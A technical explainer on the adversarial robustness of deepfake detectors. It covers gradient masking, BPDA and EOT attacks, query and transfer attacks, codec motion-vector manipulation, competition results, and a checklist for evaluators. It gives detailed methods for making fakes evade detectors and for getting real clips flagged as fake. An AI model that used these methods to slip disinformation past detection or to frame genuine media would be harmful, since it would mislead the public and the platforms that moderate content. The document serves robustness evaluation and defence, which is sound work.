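Thermometer encoding also made adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples, less effective. A classifier trained this way had about 50% accuracy at this budget without the encoding and only 30% with it. Athalye and colleagues explain that the classifier with the encoding had trained against the weaker attack and couldn't withstand the stronger one. Hiding the gradient from attackers also hides it from the training procedure, which needs good attacks to train the classifier on.

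Athalye and colleagues only partly broke one defence, Defense-GAN, which replaces each image of a handwritten digit with the closest one that a generative network can produce. They found misclassified images that the network can produce exactly, so a perfect version of the defence would pass them on unchanged. The real version is imprecise and often changes them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the images. The defence may provide some real protection for the other 55%, or the attack may have failed on them only because nobody has improved it yet.

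Two of the nine defences did not mask their gradients, and both used forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not push either below its claimed accuracy. One kept 47% accuracy at the budget used in the table, and the other about 15% at half that budget. Both figures were correct, although much lower than the 80% for thermometer encoding with adversarial training.

All nine papers had passed peer review, which shows that expert designers and reviewers can mistake masking for robustness. But nine papers from one conference can't show how common masking is among deepfake detectors today.

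### A defence that combines many views of an image

A more recent defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", is closer to a multimodal detector, although it classifies small photographs. It copies an image at several resolutions, adds noise, and runs all the copies through one network. Small classifiers attached at different depths of the network score each class. A fusion rule called CrossMax then combines their scores by rescaling them and keeping the third-highest for each class.

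Like the derived views of a multimodal detector, all the copies come from the same pixels, and the designers hoped that no small change would fool enough of the classifiers at once. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes Auto-PGD and Square, seemed to bear this out. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* then built up a stronger attack in stages, with a budget of 8 gray levels. The table gives the accuracy left on two collections of small photographs, using 100 images from each:

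| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws and a loss on the logits | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single improvement to the attack came from bypassing the fusion rule, CrossMax. This rule passes the gradient through only a few of the scores at a time, as fusion by maximum does in DFD-Lab. The researchers made a copy of the defence with a plain average in place of CrossMax, computed the image changes on that copy, and then tested them on the real defence. This worked far better than attacking the real defence directly.

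A faulty attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that let changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. With the bug fixed, the defence still classified 10.9% of the CIFAR-10 images and 13.6% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly against the stronger of two attacks on each image, so it was slightly robust even though it masked its gradients.

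Checking that every operation in a detector has a derivative doesn't rule out gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in image classifiers that are fully differentiable, with no step like JPEG compression.

### Detectors that read motion vectors

A similar case involves detectors of generated video that use data from video codecs. A codec such as H.264 saves space by storing most frames as changes to an earlier one. It divides the frame into blocks, looks for the most similar block in the earlier frame for each one, and stores the offset between the two, called a motion vector. These detectors use the vectors as a compact summary of how things move.

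Detectors that use a codec's motion vectors look safe from PGD because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The codec picks one best match per block, so a small enough change to the pixels leaves the vectors unchanged. Cakiroglu and colleagues investigated how large a change must be to alter them.

They define the cost of a match as the average absolute difference between the pixels of the two blocks. The codec chooses the offset with the lowest cost. Let g be the gap between the lowest cost and the second-lowest. If an attacker may change every pixel in both frames by up to ε, the difference between any two pixels changes by at most 2ε. Each cost is an average of such differences, so it also changes by at most 2ε. The gap between two costs can then shrink by at most 4ε. A motion vector is certain to survive if

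g > 4ε.

With a budget of one gray level, the gap has to exceed 4 gray levels. On CivicBench, the median gap was 0.34 gray levels for real clips and 0.15 for generated ones. Most blocks are close to a tie, which makes sense for a smooth wall or a dark suit, where neighbouring blocks look much alike.

Suppose a block of 16 × 16 = 256 pixels differs from its best match in the earlier frame by an average of 3.00 gray levels per pixel, and from the runner-up by 3.20. One pixel has the value 100, against 98 in the best match and 103 in the runner-up. If the attacker raises it to 101, its distance from the best match grows from 2 to 3 and its distance from the runner-up shrinks from 3 to 2, which narrows the gap between the averages by 2/256. Raising 26 such pixels, about a tenth of the block, by one gray level narrows the gap by 52/256, or about 0.203. The codec then chooses the runner-up and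 stores a different vector, even though the attacker hasn't changed the earlier frame.

In general, if a share q of the block's pixels can move towards the runner-up in this way, changing the current frame flips the vector whenever g < 2εq.

Cakiroglu and colleagues measured the gaps with a complete search over offsets of up to 8 pixels. At one gray level, 10.9% of blocks in real CivicBench clips and 4.8% in generated ones were guaranteed stable. At two gray levels, these shares fell to 4.7% and 1.7%. The other blocks don't all flip, since the guarantee covers the worst case and q may be small. Many flips may also move a vector by only one pixel, but larger jumps are possible. On two general video benchmarks, only 16% to 25% of blocks were guaranteed not to jump by two pixels or more at one gray level.

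Real codecs weaken the guarantee further because they also compare blocks at positions between pixels. H.264 calculates the values at these positions with a filter that can magnify a change by up to 2.64 times. A cost can then change by up to 3.64ε, so the gap has to exceed 7.28ε.

### Attacking through the real codec

A detector may keep its verdict even when individual motion vectors are unstable, since it may average over thousands of them. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore attacked three detectors that read motion vectors. They ran gradient attacks through smooth substitutes for the codec, such as a neural network that estimates optical flow. They also ran searches that use only the detector's score. Each trial altered the clip, encoded it with the actual codec and scored the result, with up to 1,000 trials per budget. They counted a clip as broken if any attack succeeded.

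The thresholds in the table let each detector flag 5% of all real CivicBench clips before any attack:

| Detector | Fakes flagged, no attack | Fakes flagged after evasion, 1 gray level | Real clips flagged after framing, 1 gray level | Real clips flagged after framing, 4 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM-MV | 11.1% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| MV-MobileNet | 8.6% | 4.5% | 34.8% | 56.5% |
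| Codec-MV | 2.8% | 0.1% | 69.6% | 73.9% |

The evasion results are less informative than the framing results, in which the attack makes genuine clips look fake, because these detectors missed most of the political fakes even without an attack. In the framing test, a change of one gray level made two of the detectors flag about 70% or more of genuine clips, even though neither has a usable gradient through the codec.

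On GenVidBench, one of the general benchmarks, the detectors performed much better before the attack. STREAM-MV flagged 78.0% of the fakes without an attack and 7.3% under an attack of two gray levels. MV-MobileNet was the exception, with its detection rate falling only from 95.6% to 72.0% at two gray levels and 71.1% at four. On the other general benchmark, AIGVDBench, MV-MobileNet fell from 56.9% to 5.7% at two gray levels.

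The 72.0% is hard to interpret. MV-MobileNet may have learned something about GenVidBench that small changes don't disturb. The search may also have been too short, since 1,000 trials are few for a clip with 11 frames and about 8.7 million pixel values. Either way, 72.0% is an upper bound on the share of fakes that would stay flagged, and the AIGVDBench result gives little reason to expect the detector to hold up on other datasets.

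Re-encoding a video can undo these attacks. When Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded the attacked clips at an ordinary quality setting, as a platform might after an upload, only 12% to 39% of the successful framings survived for STREAM-MV, MV-MobileNet and a third detector, ReStraV. Their attack search did not account for re-encoding, but an attacker who expects it can include that step.

### What if the attacker doesn't have the detector?

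A platform's engineers could accept all of this and still want a detector with hidden gradients. They might argue that few attackers will ever have its weights, so anything that makes the search harder at least increases the work an attack takes.

An attacker without the weights can't compute the detector's gradient, so masking it has no effect on them. Masking only hinders attackers who have the weights, and they can often get around it with BPDA or EOT. In this argument, the secrecy of the model protects the platform. How much protection it gives depends on how well query and transfer attacks work, since they don't use the target's gradient.

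The gradients masked by thermometer encoding were so poor that an attacker did better without them. When its designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and attacked it using full access to the model, accuracy stayed at 80%. Input changes computed on a different model that lacked the encoding lowered accuracy to 67%.

### Query attacks

Cakiroglu and colleagues used Square, a query attack that changes random square patches of the frames and keeps a change only if it moves the detector's score toward the wrong classification. They show six example clips, three generated and three real. With changes limited to one gray level, Square reversed the classification of all six by STREAM, a detector that reads the encoded video stream.

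Six chosen examples don't give a success rate. For the full test, Cakiroglu and colleagues pooled the results of Square, PGD and Auto-PGD. At one gray level, the three attacks together fooled STREAM on every clip tested, both making fake clips pass as real and making real clips look fake. The researchers also ran Square alone in a harder setting, where a simulated platform shrank and compressed every altered clip before STREAM scored it. There, at four gray levels, Square made STREAM label 38% of the real clips as fake.

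In *MS-GAGA*, Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that Square fooled two detectors of generated images on 56.3% and 56.6% of the fakes. Their method makes two altered versions of each image with variants of PGD, tests both on black-box detectors and keeps the better one. It succeeded on 99.6% and 98.8% of the fakes, but the changes were easier to see. The average structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, was only 0.69.

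A platform can make this kind of attack much harder. Square needs a numerical score after every trial, so a detector that returns only "real" or "fake" gives it far less information. Limiting uploads helps too, since an account that submits 1,000 slightly different copies of a video is easy to notice. Both measures work equally well for a detector whose gradients are not masked.

### Transfer attacks and the 2025 challenge

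Transfer attacks don't need to query the target, so query limits don't stop them. The best evidence that secrecy helps comes from a competition at the ACM Multimedia conference. *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) describes how thirteen teams altered generated images so that four detectors would accept them as real. The teams could download two of the detectors, and the organisers withheld the other two until the end.

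Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025), in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*, took third place and published their results for each detector on all 1,403 images:

| Detector | Available to the team | Images accepted as real |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 98.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 98.0% |
| ViT-B16 | No | 3.2% |
| DenseNet-121 on cosine-transform frequencies | No | 3.9% |

The team had prepared for hidden detectors by training its own ViT-B16 and attacking it along with the others, but its changes still failed on the organisers' ViT-B16. Göller and colleagues suspect differences in training, since the hidden detectors were also trained on an additional set of real faces.

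The frequency detector is especially relevant to multimodal detection. It has the same architecture as one of the detectors the team fooled 98% of the time, but its input is frequencies instead of pixels. The attack changed the frequencies too, but not in a way that fooled this detector. If the attacker can't access a multimodal detector's frequency branch, that branch may therefore resist a change that was made using another model and fools the pixel branch. But an attacker with access to the full model could target both branches.

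The winners do not seem to have done much better. Teams earned an image's SSIM for each detector it fooled, so the highest possible score was 4 × 1,403 = 5,612, and fooling only the two public detectors with invisible changes to every image would have earned 2,806. The top three teams scored 2,740, 2,709 and 2,679. Battiato and colleagues report that the top two teams' attacks transferred better, even to the ViT. Since the score multiplies success by image quality, a team that changed its images more visibly could have fooled more detectors for the same score.

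The second edition of the challenge, ACM Multimedia's *AADD-2026* (2026), was more realistic because it disclosed two of its eight detectors and put the attacked images through compression and other processing typical of social media. The winning team scored 5,562, nearly twice the third-placed team's 2,846. The scores again combine attack success with image quality, so they can't be converted into success rates, but the gap suggests that the choice of attack matters a great deal.

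### Newer results on unseen detectors

Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, used images from the 2025 challenge to test how far a better transfer attack can get. The attacker had three convolutional networks to practise on. The two targets, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, were transformers, and the attacker never queried them. ARMOR++ uses language models to choose and combine several kinds of change for each image. The table gives the share of images that the targets misclassified:

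| Attack | ViT-B/16, low-quality images | Swin-B, low-quality images | ViT-B/16, high-quality images | Swin-B, high-quality images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM repeated with momentum | 6.8% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| MS-GAGA | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| PGD from AutoAttack | 19.6% | 18.3% | 14.9% | 13.1% |
| ARMOR++ | 44.3% | 40.8% | 32.1% | 28.7% |

All four attacks fooled at least one of the practice networks on nearly every image, so secrecy still prevented more than half of the possible successes. MS-GAGA's success rate fell from about 99% in its designers' tests, where it could try images on black-box detectors, to 6% or less here. Square, which Korgialas and colleagues allowed to query only the practice networks, did even worse, fooling the targets on less than 1% of the images.

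The figures for ARMOR++ probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. It starts with a budget of 8 gray levels but can go up to 16 when it gets stuck, and its successful low-quality images have an average SSIM of about 0.69. The targets also shared training images with the practice networks and started from similar pretrained weights, whereas a commercial detector may have little in common with any network the attacker has.

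Attacks transfer better between detectors that share an architecture, pretraining or training data. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors with six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of deepfakes. They altered 2,000 fakes to fool each detector, with a perturbation limit of 8 gray levels, and tested the altered fakes on all the others. AutoAttack's success rate was 22 percentage points higher when two detectors had the same architecture. For an attack that used EOT, shared pretraining raised the success rate by 21 points and shared training data raised it by 19.

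With a single practice detector, the average success rate was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the EOT attack. It rose to 64.5% when Mamede and colleagues assumed the attacker had the best version of each fake from the whole collection. For this figure, they excluded every practice detector that shared the target's architecture or had been trained on all of the target's training fakes.

Mamede and colleagues treat this as an upper bound for their collection, because a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which version of an image works. But their rules allow only 30 or 40 practice detectors per target and two attacks, which makes 60 or 80 versions of each fake. An attacker who could upload them all and see the verdicts would reach the same 64.5%, with no gradient from the target and far fewer than 1,000 queries.

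An attacker can also design one change to fool many detectors at once. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, did this with PGD on 12 detectors for the 2026 ImageCLEF competition. In their own evaluation, they evaded 15 of 17 detectors at least 95% of the time. In the competition, their fakes evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time and other participants' detectors 57.6% of the time. Some of the fakes might have passed without any attack, so the image generator may account for part of that success.

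### What hidden gradients cost an attacker

Attacks on hidden or masked models do take more work. The strongest attack on "ensemble everything everywhere" used up to 400 steps with up to 100 random draws per step. That is as many as 40,000 gradient computations per image, a thousand times as many as 40 steps of plain PGD. ARMOR++ runs two models with 32 billion parameters each for every image it alters. Needing this much computation could discourage someone who wants to post thousands of fakes a day.

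Longer attack times are less likely to discourage someone with a single fake video to release before an election. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. They also recommend that designers assume the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can submit queries.

If the weights of a fragile detector with masked gradients leak, the attacker only has to replace the part that hides the gradient. A robust detector is harder to attack even with its weights, because a change that fools it may not exist.

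## How can an evaluator tell hidden gradients from real robustness?

An evaluator can detect many cases of hidden gradients by running several attacks and checking whether the results are consistent. For example, if a weaker attack fools the detector on more files than a stronger one, the stronger attack's search has failed. Consistent results are a good sign, but they don't prove robustness, because all the attacks may have missed the same changes that would have fooled the detector.

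### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest gradient masking: one-step attacks work better than iterative ones, black-box attacks work better than white-box ones, attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't always succeed, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and raising the limit on the perturbation doesn't raise the success rate.

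With the same perturbation budget, PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, since it recomputes the gradient after every step. If FGSM fools the detector on more files, PGD has probably got stuck. Some of the attacks on event-recognition models described earlier showed this pattern.

A black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, because an attacker who has the weights can also run every black-box attack. If a query or transfer attack succeeds on more files than PGD, as a transfer attack did against thermometer encoding, PGD is missing adversarial changes that exist.

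If an attack can change a file without limit, it should always succeed, because it could replace every value in a fake with those of a genuine recording. Failure therefore suggests that the detector's gradients are masked. This test needs more care when a detector checks both picture and sound. If the attacker can change only the picture, the detector can rightly keep flagging a clip for its fake sound, so a failed attack is not evidence of masking. The evaluator has to remove the limit on both inputs.

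Random sampling shouldn't find a change that fools the detector where PGD found none, because noise is a very inefficient way to raise the loss. If it does, PGD wasn't following a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Finding no such change is only weak evidence of robustness, however. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

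Finally, a larger budget should help the attack, because it permits every change that a smaller one does. If accuracy rises with the budget instead, the gradients may be hidden. On VGG-16, one of the ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 0% accuracy at 64 gray levels but 45.3% at 255. With a loss on the logits, accuracy was 0% at both budgets. Evaluators should use an iterative attack for this check, since FGSM can get worse at larger budgets even when the gradients are good.

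### A defence that passed the checklist

A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of masking that the list misses.

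They studied parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns during training how strong the noise should be. Its designers had checked for the five signs and found none. Popovic and colleagues trained an image classifier on attacked images, with and without the noise, and then ran PGD with 10 steps and five restarts. For the EOT version of the attack, they averaged 25 gradients at every step. The table gives the accuracy left for one version of the defence:

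| Budget in gray levels | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

At 4 gray levels, the noise seemed to add almost 10 percentage points of robust accuracy, but under EOT the noisy network did more than 6 points worse than the plain one. EOT makes no difference to the plain network, which has no randomness to average over. The noise had therefore masked the gradients without making the network more robust. Much of the remaining 44.5% accuracy may still reflect real robustness, since both networks had adversarial training.

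The checklist probably missed the problem because a single noisy gradient still points in roughly the right direction. PGD therefore does less damage than it could, but it still beats FGSM, white-box attacks still beat black-box ones, and larger budgets still make attacks more effective, as they should. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but caution that even with EOT the checklist may not catch every case.

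Researchers still treat the absence of warning signs as evidence that a model is free of masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of a system that locates objects in images, argues against masking partly because white-box attacks had a strong effect and transfer attacks had almost none. It leaves query attacks and a full adaptive evaluation to future work. The noise-injection defence also showed no sign of black-box attacks beating white-box ones, so that comparison can't rule out masking.

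### AutoAttack and its four parts

A badly tuned attack can make any detector look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the tuning. Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far.
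- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- Fast adaptive boundary (FAB) uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the classification, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 defended classifiers without random components, and in all but one case accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight.

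One of these classifiers shows why it matters to use different kinds of attack. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, while FAB did not reduce it from the original 79.3%. Square, which does not use the gradient, reduced it to 20.4%, far lower than the gradient-based attacks did, which is one of the warning signs of hidden gradients. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.5%, lower than any single attack did, because they succeeded on partly different images.

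### Why a two-class detector needs another loss

As with the ballot classifiers, DLR doesn't work on a detector with only two classes, because it needs a third logit. The full formula is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits of all. The division cancels the scale of the logits, so a network can't weaken the attack by multiplying all its logits by 100.

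With two classes, replacing the third-largest logit with the second-largest wouldn't help. The numerator and denominator would always have the same magnitude, so the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified file and +1 for every other file. Because this loss is flat almost everywhere, the evaluator's own choice of loss would mask the gradient. The version of DLR in AutoAttack's standard set also uses the fourth-largest logit, so it needs at least four classes.

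The remedy is again to use the plain difference between the two logits. If a detector has a single logit z, the evaluator can give AutoAttack two logits, 0 for "real" and z − t for "fake", where t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is the logit at which the score reaches the detector's threshold τ. AutoAttack then counts an attack as successful when the score drops below τ instead of 0.5.

AutoAttack also requires a single image with values between 0 and 1 and a single budget. For a video with sound, the evaluator can divide each change to the frames or the audio by that input's budget, as in the two-number example, and search over the resulting fractions.

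### Where AutoAttack fails

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it is still a common choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, presents it as a response to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. But AutoAttack can overestimate robustness by a wide margin.

*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes a simple way to make a classifier look more robust than it is. The researchers placed a small denoising network in front of an image classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data. This masked the gradients so well that PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. The gradient-free Square attack still succeeded some of the time, until the researchers combined three such models and picked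 one at random for each prediction. With adversarially trained classifiers, the combination kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

A failed query attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the detector makes random choices. AutoAttack has a separate mode for such models, but that mode contains only gradient attacks, and users can easily miss the warning that suggests it. A detector can also be random by accident. If an evaluator leaves a PyTorch model in training mode, dropout keeps switching off random units during the test.

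An attack can also aim at the wrong outcome. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested a defence that gives every class a dummy twin. If an altered picture of a cat lands in the "dummy cat" class, the defence converts the answer back to "cat". An attack that only lowers the "cat" logit tends to push the picture into the dummy class, so it fails. The defence appeared to have 58.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but lowering the logits of both the true class and its twin reduced the figure to 29.5%.

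An evaluator can easily make the same mistake with an audio-visual detector that sorts clips into four classes by which tracks are fake. Moving a clip from "both fake" to "only the sound fake" raises the loss, but the detector still flags the clip. To evade detection, the attack must raise the "both real" logit above the other three.

### A test sequence for picture and sound

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviewed nine sources on evaluation and found no single procedure for detecting gradient masking across deterministic, random and multimodal systems. An evaluator of a two-input detector therefore has to assemble a procedure from general advice. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, blame many unreliable results on mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation.

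Before attacking, the evaluator should fix the threshold, the test files and a limit on how much the attack may change each input. The evaluator should also plan to test both evasion (making a fake pass as real) and framing (making a real file look fake), and report the results separately, because a combined accuracy can hide a complete failure on one of them. One ballot classifier kept 50% accuracy at a limit of 16 gray levels because the attack fooled it on every empty bubble and on none of the filled ones.

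The tests can then run in this order:

1. Check the gradients. At every step, record the largest gradient entry for the pixels and for the audio samples separately. If either is exactly zero, PGD can't use that input. If both are nonzero, move each input a tiny distance along its gradient and compare the change in the loss with the predicted change.
2. Vary the search. Add steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising, and try several step sizes. Then repeat the attack with larger budgets, up to an unlimited one.
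3. Attack the logit as well as the cross-entropy loss. On a two-class detector without random choices, a clear gap between the results points to rounding.
4. Attack the picture alone, the sound alone and both together. If the joint attack fools fewer files than a single-input one, the search is at fault, and some joint runs should start from the best single-input results.
5. Add a query attack and a transfer attack. They often do poorly on real detectors, so their failure says little, but a success where PGD failed reveals a change that PGD missed.
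6. Design an adaptive attack for this detector. Use BPDA for a face crop or a codec, EOT for random frames, and an average in place of a maximum in the fusion step.
7. Combine the results file by file. Count a file as robust only if the detector classified it correctly under every attack.

*Keep It Real* (2025), which studies defences that compress an image before classifying it, adds a control to the gradient check. In a test of one defence, the researchers replaced the gradient with random noise, and the attack worked about as well as before. The real gradient had evidently been of little use to the attack, so they attributed the defence's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

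Designing the adaptive attack takes the most thought. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to ask which attack could defeat their defence, and why existing attacks might work badly on it. They consider default settings insufficient even for the best existing attacks, because other researchers tuned those settings on other defences. For defences that use randomness, Talluri proposes at least 50 draws, more than the 10 to 30 common in earlier work.

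Random choices also complicate the final count, because a detector may misclassify a file once by chance. Croce and Hein repeated each test five times and, for each image, used the attack that did best on average.

If any test exposes a fault in the search, the evaluator should repair the attack and run the sequence again.

### Two invented detectors

Suppose two detectors, A and B, flag every fake before an attack. The table gives the share of fakes that they still flag afterwards. All the figures are invented, and every attack except the last has the same budget:

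| Attack | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 80% | 58% |
| PGD, 200 steps with restarts | 79% | 56% |
| Query attack | 35% | 60% |
| PGD, unlimited budget | 62% | 0% |

An evaluator who ran only the first two attacks would choose A. The longer search gained just one percentage point, which could mean either that PGD had found nearly all the adversarial examples there were to find or that it had no useful gradient to follow.

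The other two rows show that PGD is failing on A. The query attack used only the detector's scores, yet it fooled A on 65% of the fakes, compared with 21% for the longer PGD attack. Even with an unlimited perturbation budget, which would allow the attacker to replace each fake with a genuine clip, PGD failed on 62% of the fakes. So A's gradients are suspect. The next step is to find the component that spoils them and repair the attack, after which PGD should do at least about as well as the query attack.

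A's robust accuracy on fakes is at most 35%, and it may be much lower. If the fakes A missed under PGD were all ones it caught under the query attack, it caught only 35 − 21 = 14% of fakes under both attacks.

B shows none of the warning signs in these tests. The longer search does slightly better than the shorter one, PGD beats the query attack, and attacks with an unlimited budget always succeed. But this pattern doesn't prove that B is robust, since a detector with injected noise could produce it too. An attack with EOT, or one designed around B's fusion step, might cut the 56% to 30%.

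The table doesn't prove that B is more robust than A. PGD fooled B on 44% of the fakes and the query attack on 40%. If these were entirely different fakes, B detected only 16% under both attacks. The two sets probably overlap a lot, but the evaluator needs the result for each file to know.

### Upper and lower bounds

However many attacks an evaluator runs, the share of files that the detector still classifies correctly under all of them is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but the defender has to rule out every possible attack to show that it works. Certification methods attempt this by looking for a mathematical proof, for each file, that no change within the budget can reverse the verdict.

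One certification method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every number in the network that covers all the values the number could take under attack. It does this layer by layer, up to the final score. If the lowest possible score is above the threshold, the attack cannot change the detector's decision on that file.

The two-number detector from the section on PGD shows how this works. Its score was

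s = 0.6 − v − 0.1a + 1.5va,

and it flagged a clip when s was positive. Suppose the attacker may use only 30% of each budget, so v and a lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Then −v is at least −0.3, −0.1a is at least −0.03 and 1.5va is at least −0.135. The score is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.03 − 0.135 = 0.135, and the clip stays flagged whatever the attacker does. The calculation uses no gradients, so masking can't distort it.

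At 38% of the budget, the same calculation gives a lowest score of about −0.03, so it can't certify the clip. The clip is still safe, because an attacker can only lower the score to about 0.04. The calculated score is too low because the method takes the worst value of each term separately, and no single attack can produce all of them at once. For example, when v is positive, −0.1a is lowest for a positive a, while 1.5va is lowest for a negative a.

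Robust accuracy thus lies between the share of files that a method can certify and the accuracy that remains under the best attack. For one classifier of handwritten digits that Croce and Hein tested, certification had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, which leaves only about 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

Another method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a file and takes the most common answer. Its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

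One counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a robust accuracy of 60% already allows for failures, as Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. They also argue that this kind of average reveals little about the weakest cases. To create weak cases, they mislabeled 1% of a classifier's training images and used adversarial training. PGD then restored the original label for 91.1% of the images whose wrong label the classifier had learned, while its success rate on ordinary images was 36.8%. The gap is unsurprising, because they had picked images close to the border between two classes and given them labels that conflicted with the rest of the data, and it doesn't show that the 36.8% figure was wrong.

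Certificates can be wrong too. Talluri cites research that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. A proof also covers only the system it describes. For instance, Cakiroglu and colleagues' simpler guarantee for motion vectors assumes that the codec compares blocks only at whole-pixel positions, so it doesn't hold for H.264.

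## Which published detectors look robust because their gradients mislead the attack?

The clearest published case is CNNSpot, a detector of generated images. An iterative attack fooled it on 52% of one test set when the attack began at the unaltered image, and on 78% when it began at a random point within the budget. Several multimodal detectors also look far more robust than other undefended detectors, but their designers have not run the tests that would show whether they are.

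### CNNSpot with and without a random start

In *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (first posted in July 2024 and since revised), Diao, Zhai and colleagues studied detectors that take a single image, with no sound or caption. They attacked real and generated images that each detector had classified correctly, with a budget of 8 gray levels and ten steps of 2. The steps add up to 20 gray levels, so each attack could reach the edge of its budget.

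The table gives attack success rates when the attacker has full access to the detector. ProGAN, Stable Diffusion and StyleGAN2 generated the fakes. FPBA, Diao and colleagues' own attack, averages gradients over random changes to the image's frequencies and over several versions of the detector's last layer.

| Detector and fakes | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with momentum | PGD | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
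| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 52.1% | 52.1% | 78.3% | 98.9% |
| MobileNet, ProGAN | 75.4% | 75.4% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| CNNSpot, Stable Diffusion | 78.3% | 78.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| MobileNet, Stable Diffusion | 58.9% | 59.0% | 97.1% | 100% |
| CNNSpot, StyleGAN2 faces | 67.5% | 67.5% | 100% | 100% |
| MobileNet, StyleGAN2 faces | 60.4% | 60.4% | 100% | 100% |

Over the first four rows, I-FGSM succeeded on 66.2% of the images on average and PGD on 93.1%. The two attacks used the same budget and number of steps and differed only in PGD's random start. An evaluator who used I-FGSM alone would have concluded that about a third of the images were safe, although PGD succeeded on most of them.

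I-FGSM has the same success rate with and without momentum in five rows of the table, and the rates differ by 0.1 points in the sixth. Momentum changes the path of an attack, so it should fool at least a few different images. A gradient of exactly zero at the start could explain why it made so little difference for the images that weren't fooled. I-FGSM would never move from its starting point on those images, and momentum wouldn't help because it only carries earlier gradients forward.

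Rounding could produce such zeros because Diao and colleagues attacked the cross-entropy loss. This masking mostly affects fakes that the detector flags confidently, so a success rate near 50% could mean that I-FGSM fooled nearly every real image and hardly any fakes.

Diao and colleagues don't report the I-FGSM results separately for real and fake images, but one of their transfer tests shows how much the two rates can differ. Changes that FPBA computed on CNNSpot fooled another detector, LGrad, on 85.8% of the fakes but only 14.6% of the real images, for an average of 50.2%.

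### What the gradient plots add

Diao and colleagues suspected gradient masking because momentum usually makes an attack stronger. They plotted about 75,000 entries of CNNSpot's loss gradient for 500 ProGAN-set images altered by each attack. After I-FGSM, with or without momentum, most entries lay close to zero. When they gave the momentum attack a random start, the entries grew.

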